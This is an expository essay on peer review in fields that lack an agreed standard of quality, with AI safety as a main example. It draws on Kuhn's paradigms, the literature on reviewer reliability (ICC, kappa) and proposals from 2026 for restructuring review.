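# Peer review in fields without an agreed standard of quality

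## Fields without an agreed standard of quality

Peer review is the judgement of research by others in the same field or a nearby one. Journals use it to choose articles, conferences to choose papers, and funding bodies to choose projects. Its main formal elements came into general use in scientific publishing only in the mid-twentieth century, according to *What is open peer review?*, a systematic review from 2017. Reviewers in many fields share a fairly settled idea of what a good result looks like, but this is missing in some younger fields, such as AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI systems), consciousness science, and global priorities research (the study of which problems most deserve money and effort). People in those fields still have to accept papers, award grants and tell their colleagues how to do better.

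### What a review is for

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists three functions of a review: catching mistakes (verification), helping an editor or funder select work (gate-keeping), and giving the author feedback (improvement). All three require some idea of what good work is, but selection requires the most. A conference that has room for only 100 of 400 papers cannot choose them from lists of faults alone. Somebody has to decide whether a careful study of a small question is better than a shaky study of a large one.

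Correcting errors requires less agreement on standards, since a wrong sign in an equation is wrong by any standard. But a reviewer who objects to a missing control experiment assumes a norm about which controls such a study must have. Feedback also depends on agreed standards. If one reviewer tells an author to add a proof and another wants less mathematics and more data, the author cannot follow both without deciding what the paper should become.

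Some journals have responded by asking reviewers only whether a work is sound, and not whether it is novel or important. *What is open peer review?* makes this distinction and cites PLOS ONE and PeerJ as examples. Reviewers then avoid a heavily contested question, but this helps less where researchers also dispute what makes a method sound.

Even established disciplines define the reviewer's job loosely. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) quotes a complaint by Rogers and Augenstein that peer review forces reviewers to make "apples-to-oranges comparisons". It also cites Chauvin and colleagues, who evaluated biomedical publications and found that the most important tasks for reviewers did not match the tasks that journal editors most often requested. A young field has the same vagueness, and it also lacks an agreed standard of quality.

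### Paradigms and the period before them

The usual vocabulary for that further problem comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science rests on paradigms. The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, defines a paradigm as a past achievement unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* is one example. Students learn their field by working through such achievements, which then serve as models for their own research.

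According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles, suggests approaches to them, and is the standard by which scientists measure the quality of a proposed solution. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn gives the example of an instrument for determining the wavelengths of light. Its builder must show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it produces are the ones that enter the theory as wavelengths. If that demonstration has a gap, colleagues may conclude that the builder "has measured nothing at all".

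This standard does not have to be a list of rules. Kuhn observed that scientists can agree that Newton or Lavoisier solved a group of problems and still disagree about the abstract features that make the solutions good. He compared this with the word "game", which people apply to things that resemble games they already know, without a definition that fits them all. If he was right, reviewers in a mature field can agree on their verdicts without being able to write down their criteria, and a young field will not get the same agreement just by printing criteria on a form.

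A field that does not yet have such a shared model is pre-paradigmatic. *The Route to Normal Science* describes optics before Newton as a set of competing schools. One school held that light was particles that leave a body, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that it was an interaction of that medium with something the eye gives off. Each school gave most weight to the observations that its own theory explained best. Because writers could not assume any shared beliefs, each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and responded to the other schools as much as to nature. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* says that such periods are full of debates about legitimate methods, problems and standards of solution, but that these "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement".

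In Kuhn's account of electrical research, Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, did most to end the dispute by winning over the next generation. The jar came from attempts to bottle electricity by researchers who thought of it as a fluid. *The Route to Normal Science* notes that Franklin's theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, so researchers reached consensus without a theory that explained all the evidence.

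Kuhn later corrected part of this picture in a postscript to the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He wrote that the early schools have paradigms too, and that as a field matures, it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. He also associated paradigms with groups of practitioners, often of about a hundred people, rather than with subject matters. In peer review, reviewers from one school may therefore agree well with each other, and the difficulty begins when an editor chooses reviewers from two schools.

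Some such boundaries remain even in mature fields. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it displays no molecular spectrum.

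### Why people call AI safety pre-paradigmatic

Several introductions to AI safety apply Kuhn's label "pre-paradigmatic" to the field. The textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, calls it "still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree on the core problems, the difficulties and the main threat models (accounts of how harm would come about). For example, some expect AI systems to take over, while others expect a gradual loss of control. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, instead bases the label on the lack of an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but states that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses the label because the field has no universally agreed description of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

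These descriptions come from insiders, who disagree about whether the problems themselves are in dispute. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) make a more developed argument in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguishing three ideals that researchers pursue under the word "alignment". Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want. Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. Under Takeover Avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

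They mainly argue that progress towards one ideal can be a step back from another. For example, research might make a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) state fewer falsehoods. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome this, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent, and may want specific countermeasures first. Two reviewers could therefore accept every number in such a paper and still disagree over whether it moved the field forward.

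Jha and colleagues argue from concepts and examples because, they say, researchers must understand the disagreements before they can count them. They also grant that some projects, such as filtering a model's training data, serve several ideals at once. Their paper is good evidence that standards in AI safety can conflict, but it does not establish how often reviewers face such conflicts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) supports the weaker claim that "value alignment" still lacks an agreed meaning.

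It is less certain that Kuhn's scheme fits the field at all. He left open which parts of social science had acquired paradigms, and he set medicine, technology and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an external social need. AI safety has a good deal in common with those fields. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* reports that some people prefer to call it "non-paradigmatic" because it may never settle on a single paradigm. Kuhn also warns in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles with an assured solution, and that a paradigm can insulate researchers from such problems. Review might become much easier in a field that acquired a paradigm, but the field might also have more difficulty serving its original purpose.

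### Four sources of disagreement

Reviewers can give different verdicts even when they hold the same standards. In an invented example, three reviewers, Ito, Brandt and Cole, receive a paper about a language model that usually answers "I don't know" when a user asks about a person who does not exist. The authors claim that a single pattern of activity inside the network causes this answer. When they suppress the pattern, the model makes up a biography, and when they add it, the model answers "I don't know" even about famous people. They tested only one small model.

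First, reviewers make mistakes. Ito recommends rejection because the authors never checked whether suppressing a random pattern has the same effect, but the check is in an appendix. Brandt praises the paper as the first of its kind, unaware that another group published the same finding earlier. Pointing to the relevant page would correct either mistake. Reviewers in any field make mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding and locating errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. When one reviewer notices a flaw and another overlooks it, their scores diverge even if they share the same standards.

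If Ito and Brandt clear up their mistakes, they may still hold different empirical beliefs. Ito expects the pattern to hold in much larger models, and Brandt expects it to disappear. They agree that a finding confined to one small model would be minor, so their disagreement is about what happens in larger models. An experiment could settle it, though probably not before the reviews are due. An editor who sees only the two scores cannot tell this disagreement from a clash of standards.

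Next, let them agree about the larger models as well. Both now give the paper 8 out of 10 for originality and 4 out of 10 for rigour. Ito puts 70 per cent of the weight on originality and 30 per cent on rigour, and Brandt does the reverse:

- Ito: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8
- Brandt: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2

If the conference accepts papers that score 6 or more, Ito votes for the paper and Brandt against it. They use the same criteria but give them different weights, much as Kuhn thought scientists share values such as simplicity but apply them differently. No further experiment on the model would make their scores agree.

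Cole's objection is different. Cole accepts all the measurements but denies that a pattern is a mechanism just because removing it abolishes a behaviour. Cutting the power cable silences a radio, but the cable doesn't explain how the radio plays music. Cole takes a mechanism to be a step-by-step account of how the network gets from the question to the answer, and by that definition the authors have offered none. A low mark for rigour would misreport this objection, because Cole doubts that there is a result to mark. The dispute resembles those Kuhn described among opticians.

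Reviewers disagree about standards only when they weigh criteria differently or differ on what counts as a result. The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. More time and a conversation between reviewers can remove errors, and further experiments can remove differences of empirical belief. If reviewers weigh criteria differently, a conference can announce how much weight it wants them to give originality. For a disagreement like Cole's, it may need reviewers who share the authors' idea of a result, and Jha and colleagues recommend that major venues build separate reviewer pools for different areas of alignment.

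Real disagreements are harder to sort than invented ones because a dispute over what counts as a contribution often depends partly on a factual belief. Jha and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible. That seems too quick, since a person could take the risk seriously and still think that researchers should give present harms priority. But they are surely right that some of the disagreement is about what will happen. New evidence could reduce that part without resolving the rest.

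### Agreement and validity

There is no answer key for the quality of research, although there is a partial one for errors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes SPOT, a collection of 83 manuscripts with 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. Other researchers plant errors in papers deliberately. In both cases, a review can be checked for whether it finds the known errors. A paper as a whole has no single correct review, so GEM, another method in the survey, estimates how much information a review shares with other people's reviews of the same paper. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* uses later citations to measure a paper's value, and notes that this assumption may be controversial.

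Researchers who study peer review therefore often measure agreement, which they can do without knowing the quality of the work. They give the same work to several reviewers independently and calculate how closely the verdicts match, using statistics such as the intraclass correlation and kappa. Editors and funders, however, want validity, meaning judgements that track the quality of the work.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Ito, Brandt and Cole might all score the paper highly because its authors work at a famous laboratory, or all miss the same flaw. Early writers on electricity shared an omission on a larger scale. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, almost none of their descriptions mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce seemed mechanical, and investigators only later recognised it as electrical repulsion, so a second reviewer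 at the time would probably not have caught the omission.

The opposite case takes a little arithmetic. Treat each reviewer's score as the paper's true quality plus a personal error, and let the errors be independent of each other and of quality. If quality varies across papers with a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 3, then:

- the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25;
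- the correlation between one reviewer's score and quality is 1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5;
- the correlation between the average of twelve reviewers and quality is 1 / √(1 + 3/12), or about 0.89.

Any two of these reviewers agree poorly, but twelve of them together judge well. Suppose instead that every score reflects a shared bias unrelated to quality, such as the fame of the laboratory, plus the reviewer's personal error. If the bias has a variance of 1 and the personal errors have a variance of only 0.1, two reviewers' scores correlate at about 0.91. These scores carry no information about quality, and adding reviewers does not help.

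Low agreement between reviewers is still a reason for caution, because few papers get twelve reviewers. In the first version of the model, the average score from three reviewers correlates with quality at about 0.71, so the result still depends a good deal on chance.

The model also assumes that all reviewers are estimating the same quality, which Cole's objection calls into doubt. If half the available reviewers share Cole's idea of a mechanism and half share Ito's, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion in the pool. That average will change whenever the editor invites more people from one side.

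## Arguments over whether reviewer disagreement is a fault

### The psychometric argument

Psychologists who design tests treat disagreement between examiners as a defect. If two examiners give the same essay very different marks, at least one of the marks depends on something other than the essay. Some researchers apply this reasoning to peer review. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, sets out their assumptions before criticising them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

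1. Every submission has an overall quality that lies on a single scale, and reviewers are trying to detect it.
2. If reviewers give the same submission different scores, the process is unreliable.
3. An unreliable test is not valid.
4. Reviewers do give the same submission different scores.
5. Therefore peer review is not a valid measure of quality.

The assumption of a single scale is easy to miss because it is built into the statistics. To calculate how well verdicts such as "accept", "revise" and "reject" match, researchers often have to assign numbers to the verdicts or to the distances between them. Lee points out that these numbers are arbitrary.

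Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that reviewers disagree. Lee puts the typical reliability of a single examiner at more than 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essays and about 0.2 for the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Some psychometricians want reviewers to reach 0.8 or 0.9, but most measurements of reviewers' reliability fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

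Unreliability alone does not show that reviews are invalid. In the earlier model with independent errors, a reviewer who agrees poorly with others can still track quality to some degree. A reliability of 0.3 allows a correlation with quality of about 0.55.

Averaging several reviewers' ratings makes the result more reliable. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1991, reprinted 1993) reported low agreement between reviewers in psychology, sociology, medicine and physics. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies, including one in which Stricker compared a single reviewer to a single question on a test. If one reviewer has reliability ρ, the average of k reviewers has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.30, two reviewers reach 0.46 and three reach 0.56, but reaching 0.8 takes ten.

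These calculations weaken the psychometric argument, but they share its assumption that reviewers are interchangeable instruments all measuring the same quality.

### Kuhn's five values and Lee's reply

Lee argues against that view, drawing on Kuhn's essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977). Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, meaning that its consequences match observation; consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories; scope beyond the facts it was built to explain; simplicity; and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Kuhn thought that scientists share these values but can still have good reasons to choose differently between two theories.

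Kuhn argued that scientists who share the same values can still judge theories differently, because the values can conflict and each is imprecise. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler in some respects than the older Earth-centred one, but at first it was no more accurate, and it conflicted with the physics of its day. Even simplicity could be measured in different ways. An astronomer who measured it by the labour of calculating a planet's position would have found little to choose between the two systems, while one who counted the circles needed to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion would have preferred Copernicus's. Kuhn also saw a benefit in such disagreement. A new theory usually starts out with serious problems, so if all scientists applied one rule, they might all abandon it too early or all adopt it too early. When they judge differently, some develop the new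 theory while others improve the old one.

Lee extends this to the criteria on a review form. Two reviewers may agree that novelty matters but disagree about whether a paper is novel, because they started with different ideas about how a paper should be new. In medicine, valuing novelty means preferring trials that favour a new therapy over the standard one, while in the social and behavioural sciences it means preferring new effects to replications. Lee expects the same kind of difference within a single discipline. Ito and Brandt gave the invented paper identical marks and weighted them differently, but on Lee's account the marks themselves may differ for good reasons.

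Some evidence fits this account. Cicchetti reports that reviewers' ratings of a paper's importance correlated at 0.73 with their recommendations, although agreement between reviewers on importance was only 0.28. The reviewers seem to have shared the criterion but applied it differently. Lee also cites a study by Fiske and Fogg of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same paper rarely made the same critical points. That result is harder to interpret, because if a paper has twenty faults and each reviewer mentions five at random, they will share only about one, even with identical standards. The reviewers may have had different ideas of what matters, or they may just have read the paper incompletely.

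Lee's reply most weakens the assumption that quality lies on a single scale, and therefore the inference that reviewers who disagree must be giving invalid scores. Suppose that a paper's quality is the sum of its theoretical merit and its statistical merit, that the two vary equally and are unrelated, and that one reviewer scores only the theory and the other only the statistics, both perfectly. Their scores will not correlate at all, so a psychometrician who looked only at agreement would judge the panel invalid. Yet each score correlates with quality at 0.71, and the average of the two correlates with it perfectly.

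But the example shows only that low agreement can be harmless. Lee does not claim that peer review works as it should, and says nobody has measured how much of the disagreement is reasonable. Known biases explain little of it. In Australian grant reviews, for instance, reviewers nominated by applicants gave higher scores, but such effects explained only a small part of the variation. The rest could be reasonable difference, carelessness or noise.

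Lee thinks reasonable disagreement is easiest to defend during a scientific revolution, when each camp can point to real successes and no available evidence settles which successes matter most. She leaves open whether it can be defended in periods of normal science. A field without a paradigm looks more like the revolutionary case, so her defence should apply more strongly there. But in such a field, principled objections are also harder to distinguish from loyalty to one's own school.

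Even reasonable disagreement can harm authors by making their success depend on what Lee, quoting an earlier study, calls the "luck of the reviewer draw". In *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, Esarey simulated several review systems and found that chance strongly affected acceptance under all of them, partly because reviewers differed in their standards. Lee discusses a remedy from Hargens and Herting that doesn't require reviewers to agree. A discipline's prestigious journals can accept most submissions if there are few of them, as the main journals in astronomy and physics do, or reject more if there are many, since an unlucky author can try another. Authors in a young field with only one or two selective venues have neither high acceptance rates nor many other places to submit.

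A psychometrician could ask only for agreement among editors, who may have good reasons to choose reviewers with different views. Lee found almost no research on whether editors agree. She expects the same difficulty there, because two editors can also disagree about the ways in which a paper should be novel or significant.

### The replies to Cicchetti

Several of the replies to Cicchetti go further than Lee and argue that editors should want disagreement. Kraemer, a specialist in the statistics of agreement, warned that a "reliable" measure may only be a "highly reproducible wrong answer". She showed how agreement and validity can move in opposite directions. Let r be the share of the variation in one reviewer's scores that comes from quality, and let t be the correlation between the errors that two reviewers make about the same paper. Then:

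- agreement between two reviewers is r + (1 − r)t;
- the correlation between the average of R reviewers and quality is √( Rr / (Rr + (1 − r)(1 + (R − 1)t)) ).

With r = 0.25 and three reviewers, her formulas give these values:

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Agreement between two reviewers | Correlation of the three-reviewer average with quality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
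| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Panels further down the table agree more but are worse. Reviewers from the same school or laboratory belong near the bottom because they are likely to overlook the same things. Kraemer therefore advised editors to draw reviewers from the widest range of relevant specialties. She still wanted each reviewer to be more reliable, in the sense of being more sensitive to quality, and would remove those who praise or condemn everything. She also thought reviewers should decline papers in areas where they have a blind spot, and named one of her own, a family of statistical models whose applications she had never found convincing.

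Bailar, a former editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, rejected agreement as a goal and argued that the purpose of review is to improve decisions. An editor might send a trial of a blood-pressure drug to a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a statistician, but has no reason to expect them to reach the same verdict. Too much agreement would suggest that the editor had chosen them badly. Bailar sometimes published papers that all three reviewers wanted to reject, because he relied on their specific comments and paid little attention to their votes. He also kept using reviewers who never found a paper good enough, and allowed for their severity.

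Cicchetti objected strongly to keeping reviewers with known biases. He also argued that choosing reviewers for balance and expertise should raise both agreement and validity, since reviewers picked at random would know less and agree even less. This doesn't really contradict Bailar, who was making a different comparison. A balanced panel of experts may agree more than a random panel but less than three cardiologists. Bailar, however, admitted that nobody had devised a good measure of the quality of editorial decisions, so his belief that his methods made journals stronger rested on experience alone.

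Editors have the clearest reasons to seek disagreement where theories compete. Roediger, who had edited a journal of experimental psychology, described sending a paper that supported Theory X to one reviewer associated with Theory X and another associated with Theory Y. If the paper had a fatal flaw, both would probably reject it. Otherwise, the Theory X reviewer would often recommend publication and the Theory Y reviewer would ask for more research. An editor could easily produce agreement by inviting only like-minded reviewers, but Roediger assumed nobody would seriously propose this.

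The claim that reviewers agree on bad papers and split on the rest is plausible, but one common piece of evidence for it is weak. Cicchetti reported better agreement on rejection than on acceptance. Demorest showed that when reviewers can only accept or reject, this difference disappears after correcting for chance, because any two reviewers who split disagree about both acceptance and rejection.

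Eckberg, a sociologist, argued that agreement between reviewers bears on validity only at the extremes. Reviewers apply many criteria and cannot know every technique in a paper, so each judges the parts they understand. He demonstrated this by reviewing Cicchetti's article. He admitted he was not very familiar with kappa and could not assess most of the citations, but he complained that some numbers did not add up and said he would have sent the article back with "a scathing note". Cicchetti then corrected a figure in one table from 578 to 577 and credited Eckberg with finding the error. Even with partial expertise, Eckberg had caught something the others missed, though another competent reader might have recommended publication.

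Eckberg was perhaps not worried enough about the consequences for authors. He argued that most rejected papers appear elsewhere and that it matters little which of two decent papers comes out first. Kiesler noted that grants are different, because a delay of a few months can force an investigator to break up a research team that took years to build.

Cicchetti's best counterexample came from psychiatry. Psychiatrists who examined the same patients used to disagree so often that many considered reliable diagnosis hopeless. After the profession reworked its diagnostic manual, field trials of the new edition, DSM-III, found good agreement even in routine practice. Cicchetti expected similar progress in peer review. The case shows that disagreement which looks inherent to a field may come from loose definitions, but shared definitions can produce agreement without being good. If AI safety researchers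 defined what counts as a "mechanism" inside a language model, reviewers would agree more. If the definition were poor, they would also agree in rejecting some of the better work.

### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

Common standards across a whole science are hard to explain if reviewers can judge only parts of a paper, and specialists only parts of a science. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, proposed an explanation in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He accepted that no scientist can competently judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge some work outside their own specialty, so their areas of competence overlap. A physical chemist can assess some biochemistry, and a biochemist can assess some physiology. If biochemists began to accept careless work, physical chemists and physiologists would notice and object. Chains of such overlaps keep standards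 roughly equal without a central judge, even between an astronomer and a physician who could not follow each other's papers.

Polanyi thought that scientists value work for its plausibility, scientific importance and originality. He regarded some tension between reviewers as a normal part of science, because the demand for plausibility favours conformity while the demand for originality favours dissent.

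The mechanism depends on two conditions that young fields may not meet. An unbroken chain of people must connect any two specialties, and the people at each link must accept each other as competent. The early students of optics whom Kuhn describes met only the first condition. Their schools responded to one another but did not develop a common standard. In AI safety, a researcher who both proves theorems about idealised agents and runs experiments on language models could connect two groups, but only if each group respects the other's kind of work.

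Even where overlap exists, it may also do less to keep standards consistent than Polanyi supposed. Each pair of neighbours can tolerate a small difference in standards, and over a long chain these differences can add up to a large one. Neighbours who hold each other to the same standards may also all be wrong in the same way, which is Kraemer's problem of correlated errors.

His account also reveals a drawback of Jha and colleagues' proposal to give different areas of alignment their own reviewer pools. Authors would get reviewers who understand what they are trying to do, but if the pools had no members in common, nobody would be in a position to notice that one had become lax. A venue could reduce this risk by assigning some reviewers to two pools.

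### How to choose the first reviewers

Polanyi's neighbours must already be competent, which leads to a regress. Editors usually choose reviewers who have done good work, but somebody must first have judged that work to be good, and that judge also needed a standard and a reason for others to trust it.

Suppose a field has two schools, each of which thinks well only of its own members' work, and a journal picks new reviewers from the authors its current reviewers rate highest. If the first reviewers all come from one school, so will all the later ones. The journal will be equally stable and its reviewers will agree equally well whichever school they come from, but it will publish different papers depending on the school. The journal's records would not show which starting point was better.

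Including reviewers from both schools does not solve the problem either. A commentary on Cicchetti's article drew on Kuhn to argue that in a field without a paradigm, a representative panel of experts cannot find the real solution by negotiating. The panel can agree on a compromise, but it will reflect how many seats each school has.

Training reviewers does not solve the problem. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, observe that there is no universally accepted standard for a good review, so efforts to improve reviewers lack a reliable target. They make the same point about AI reviewers, which learn from past human reviews and inherit any flaws in them.

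Mature fields have the same regress in principle, but it rarely causes problems because their members learned from the same model achievements and so mostly agree about who is competent. A young field can stop the regress for some parts of a paper by bringing in outside reviewers. A statistician can check the statistics whatever the field's schools think of each other, and a programmer can test whether the code runs, but neither can judge whether the question was worth asking.

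### Two proposals from 2026

Two position papers start from the premise that no agreed standard is coming soon and discuss what review should look like without one. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) is about software that reviews papers, though much of its argument also applies to human reviewers. Hullman separates checks of integrity, such as a search for invented citations, from judgements of scientific value. She argues that developers of review tools blur this distinction when they show that a program can detect some sign of rigour and then treat that sign as a measure of quality.

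Hullman wants anyone who proposes such a sign to state what it is evidence of, which decision it should inform and what assumptions that use depends on. She also wants them to say how it could fail, how reviewers might misread it and how authors would adapt to it. One of her examples is robustness, the share of reasonable ways of analysing the data that give the same result. A tool might flag a paper for closer scrutiny if the share is low. This assumes that all the analyses answer the same question, and it fails if they all rely on the same faulty benchmark. Reviewers may mistake the share for the probability that the claim is true, and authors may avoid promising methods whose gains are uneven.

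Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to test how informative two such signs are: an exact replication and a statistically significant result. Both helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither improved on prior knowledge for deciding whether the reported effect had the right direction. Two reviewers who argue over a failed replication may therefore be asking different questions, and stating what the replication is evidence of would make this clear. It would not tell them which question matters more, and Hullman acknowledges that her proposal cannot settle such disputes.

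Wang and colleagues would limit the role of reviewers' judgement. They took ten criteria from the guidelines of thirteen venues and asked whether reliable evidence on each exists when reviewers decide. They found relatively reliable evidence only for completeness of reporting. Evidence was limited for five criteria, including technical correctness, and there was none for novelty, significance, clarity or fit with the venue.

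They therefore propose that the person who writes a critique should not also score the paper or recommend a decision based on it. A second evaluator would check whether the paper's contents support the critique, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the decision. Authors could challenge a judgement, and the venue would keep a record of influential judgements that turned out to be poorly supported.

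Wang and colleagues tried this on one borderline submission, with four human supervisors, an experienced area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. In one arrangement, the model wrote a critique and people checked it. In the other, people wrote critiques and the model scored and checked them. All four supervisors found checking easier than ordinary reviewing, while the area chair found the decision not clearly easier or harder. The trial shows that the procedure is feasible, but one paper is too few to show that it improves decisions.

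The procedure should work well against plain mistakes. Ito, who missed a check in the appendix, would fail the test of evidence. Cole's objection, that removing a pattern and losing a behaviour does not reveal a mechanism, is harder to handle. Cole gets the measurements right and understands the paper, so the remaining question is whether the objection is serious enough to affect the decision. A second evaluator's answer will depend on whether they share Cole's idea of a mechanism or Ito's, so the editor still has to choose between the two kinds of evaluator.

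## How far reviewers agree in mature and unsettled fields

If shared standards make reviewers agree, physicists should agree more than sociologists, and both should agree more than researchers in a field with no paradigm. Researchers have published measurements of reviewer agreement since the 1960s. The statistics they use need careful interpretation, because they can be low when reviewers nearly agree and high when reviewers differ widely.

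### The intraclass correlation and kappa

The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. Studies of peer review mostly use the version called ICC(1,1), which suits a journal where different people review different papers. It describes the reliability of a single review, not of an average. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, give the formula:

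ICC(1,1) = (MSBP − MSBR) / (MSBP + (k − 1) × MSBR)

Here k is the number of reviewers per paper. MSBP, the mean square between papers, measures how far apart the papers' average scores are. It is k times the sum of the squared differences between each paper's average and the overall average, divided by one less than the number of papers. MSBR, the mean square between reviewers of the same paper, measures how far reviewers disagree. It is the sum of the squared differences between each score and its paper's average, divided by the number of papers times (k − 1).

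Suppose that two journals each send four papers to two reviewers, who score them from 1 to 6:

| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scores | (3,4), (4,3), (4,5), (3,4) | (1,2), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6) |
| Average for each paper | 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| MSBP | 0.5 | 5.83 |
| MSBR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC(1,1) | 0 | 0.84 |

The overall average is 3.75 at both journals. At Journal A, the squared differences between the papers' averages and 3.75 add up to 0.75, so MSBP is 2 × 0.75 / 3 = 0.5. Every score lies half a point from its paper's average, so the eight squared differences add up to 2, and MSBR is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The two mean squares are equal, so the ICC is 0. At Journal B, MSBR is also 0.5 but MSBP is 5.83, so the ICC is 5.33 / 6.33, or 0.84.

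The reviewers differ by exactly one point on every paper at both journals. Journal B has the higher ICC only because its papers vary more.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funding bodies, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Reviewers' scores at the Foundation Dam lay on average 0.54 points from the mean for the application, the smallest distance of the four, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet the Foundation Dam had a lower intraclass correlation (0.18, compared with 0.26 at the Kavli Trust) because its scores covered a much narrower range.

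For verdicts such as "accept" and "reject", researchers often use kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. Suppose each reviewer accepts 40 of 100 papers. By chance they would both accept 16 and both reject 36, so Pe is 0.52. If they agree on 60 papers, κ is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. A weighted version of κ counts verdicts that are close, such as "minor revisions" and "major revisions", as partial agreement.

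Kappa also depends on the mix of papers. If two reviewers each accept 5 of 100 papers, they can agree on 92 of the 100 and still have a kappa of only 0.16.

### Agreement between journal reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. This is the same kappa as in the example above, where reviewers agreed on 60 papers and would have agreed on 52 by chance.

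The true average may be lower still. Small studies reported more agreement than large ones. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the expected reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.34 when a study covers 500 manuscripts instead of 100. They suspect that small studies get published only if they find high agreement. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported more agreement. Bornmann and colleagues therefore consider reports of high agreement less credible than reports of low agreement.

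Thelwall and Hołyst list results for individual journals. These are some of the ICCs for reviewers' overall recommendations:

| Journal | ICC | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| *American Psychologist* | 0.59 | 71 |
| *Stroke* | 0.55 | up to 12,902 |
| *American Sociological Review* | 0.28 | 322 |
| *Physiological Zoology* | 0.28 | 209 |
| *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* | 0.24 | 356 |
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 0.19 | 1,067 |
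| *Law and Society Review* | 0.17 | 251 |

The values do not follow the usual ranking of hard and soft sciences. A sociology journal and a zoology journal have the same ICC, while psychology journals appear near both ends of the range. The high value for *American Psychologist* comes from only 71 articles, so it may be partly due to chance.

The journals in Thelwall and Hołyst's survey provide little evidence that reviewers agree more about whether a paper is correct than about whether it matters. At *Social Work Research*, reviewers' scores for the correctness of the statistics had an ICC of about −0.02, so two reviewers of the same paper agreed no better than two reviewers of different papers. That figure comes from at most 54 papers, and if nearly all of them had adequate statistics, there was little variation for the reviewers to detect. At *Developmental Review*, the ICC was 0.21 for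 the validity of the conclusions and 0.11 for originality.

Thelwall and Hołyst then looked for a case in which reviewers should agree easily. They chose theoretical papers in *SciPost Physics*, an online journal that publishes its reviews, because physics is a mature science and a theorist can often follow a whole theoretical paper. Among 505 papers with at least two scored reviews, the ICC was 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour ("validity" on the journal's form). Given the sample size, these values are too close to show that reviewers agree more on one criterion than on another.

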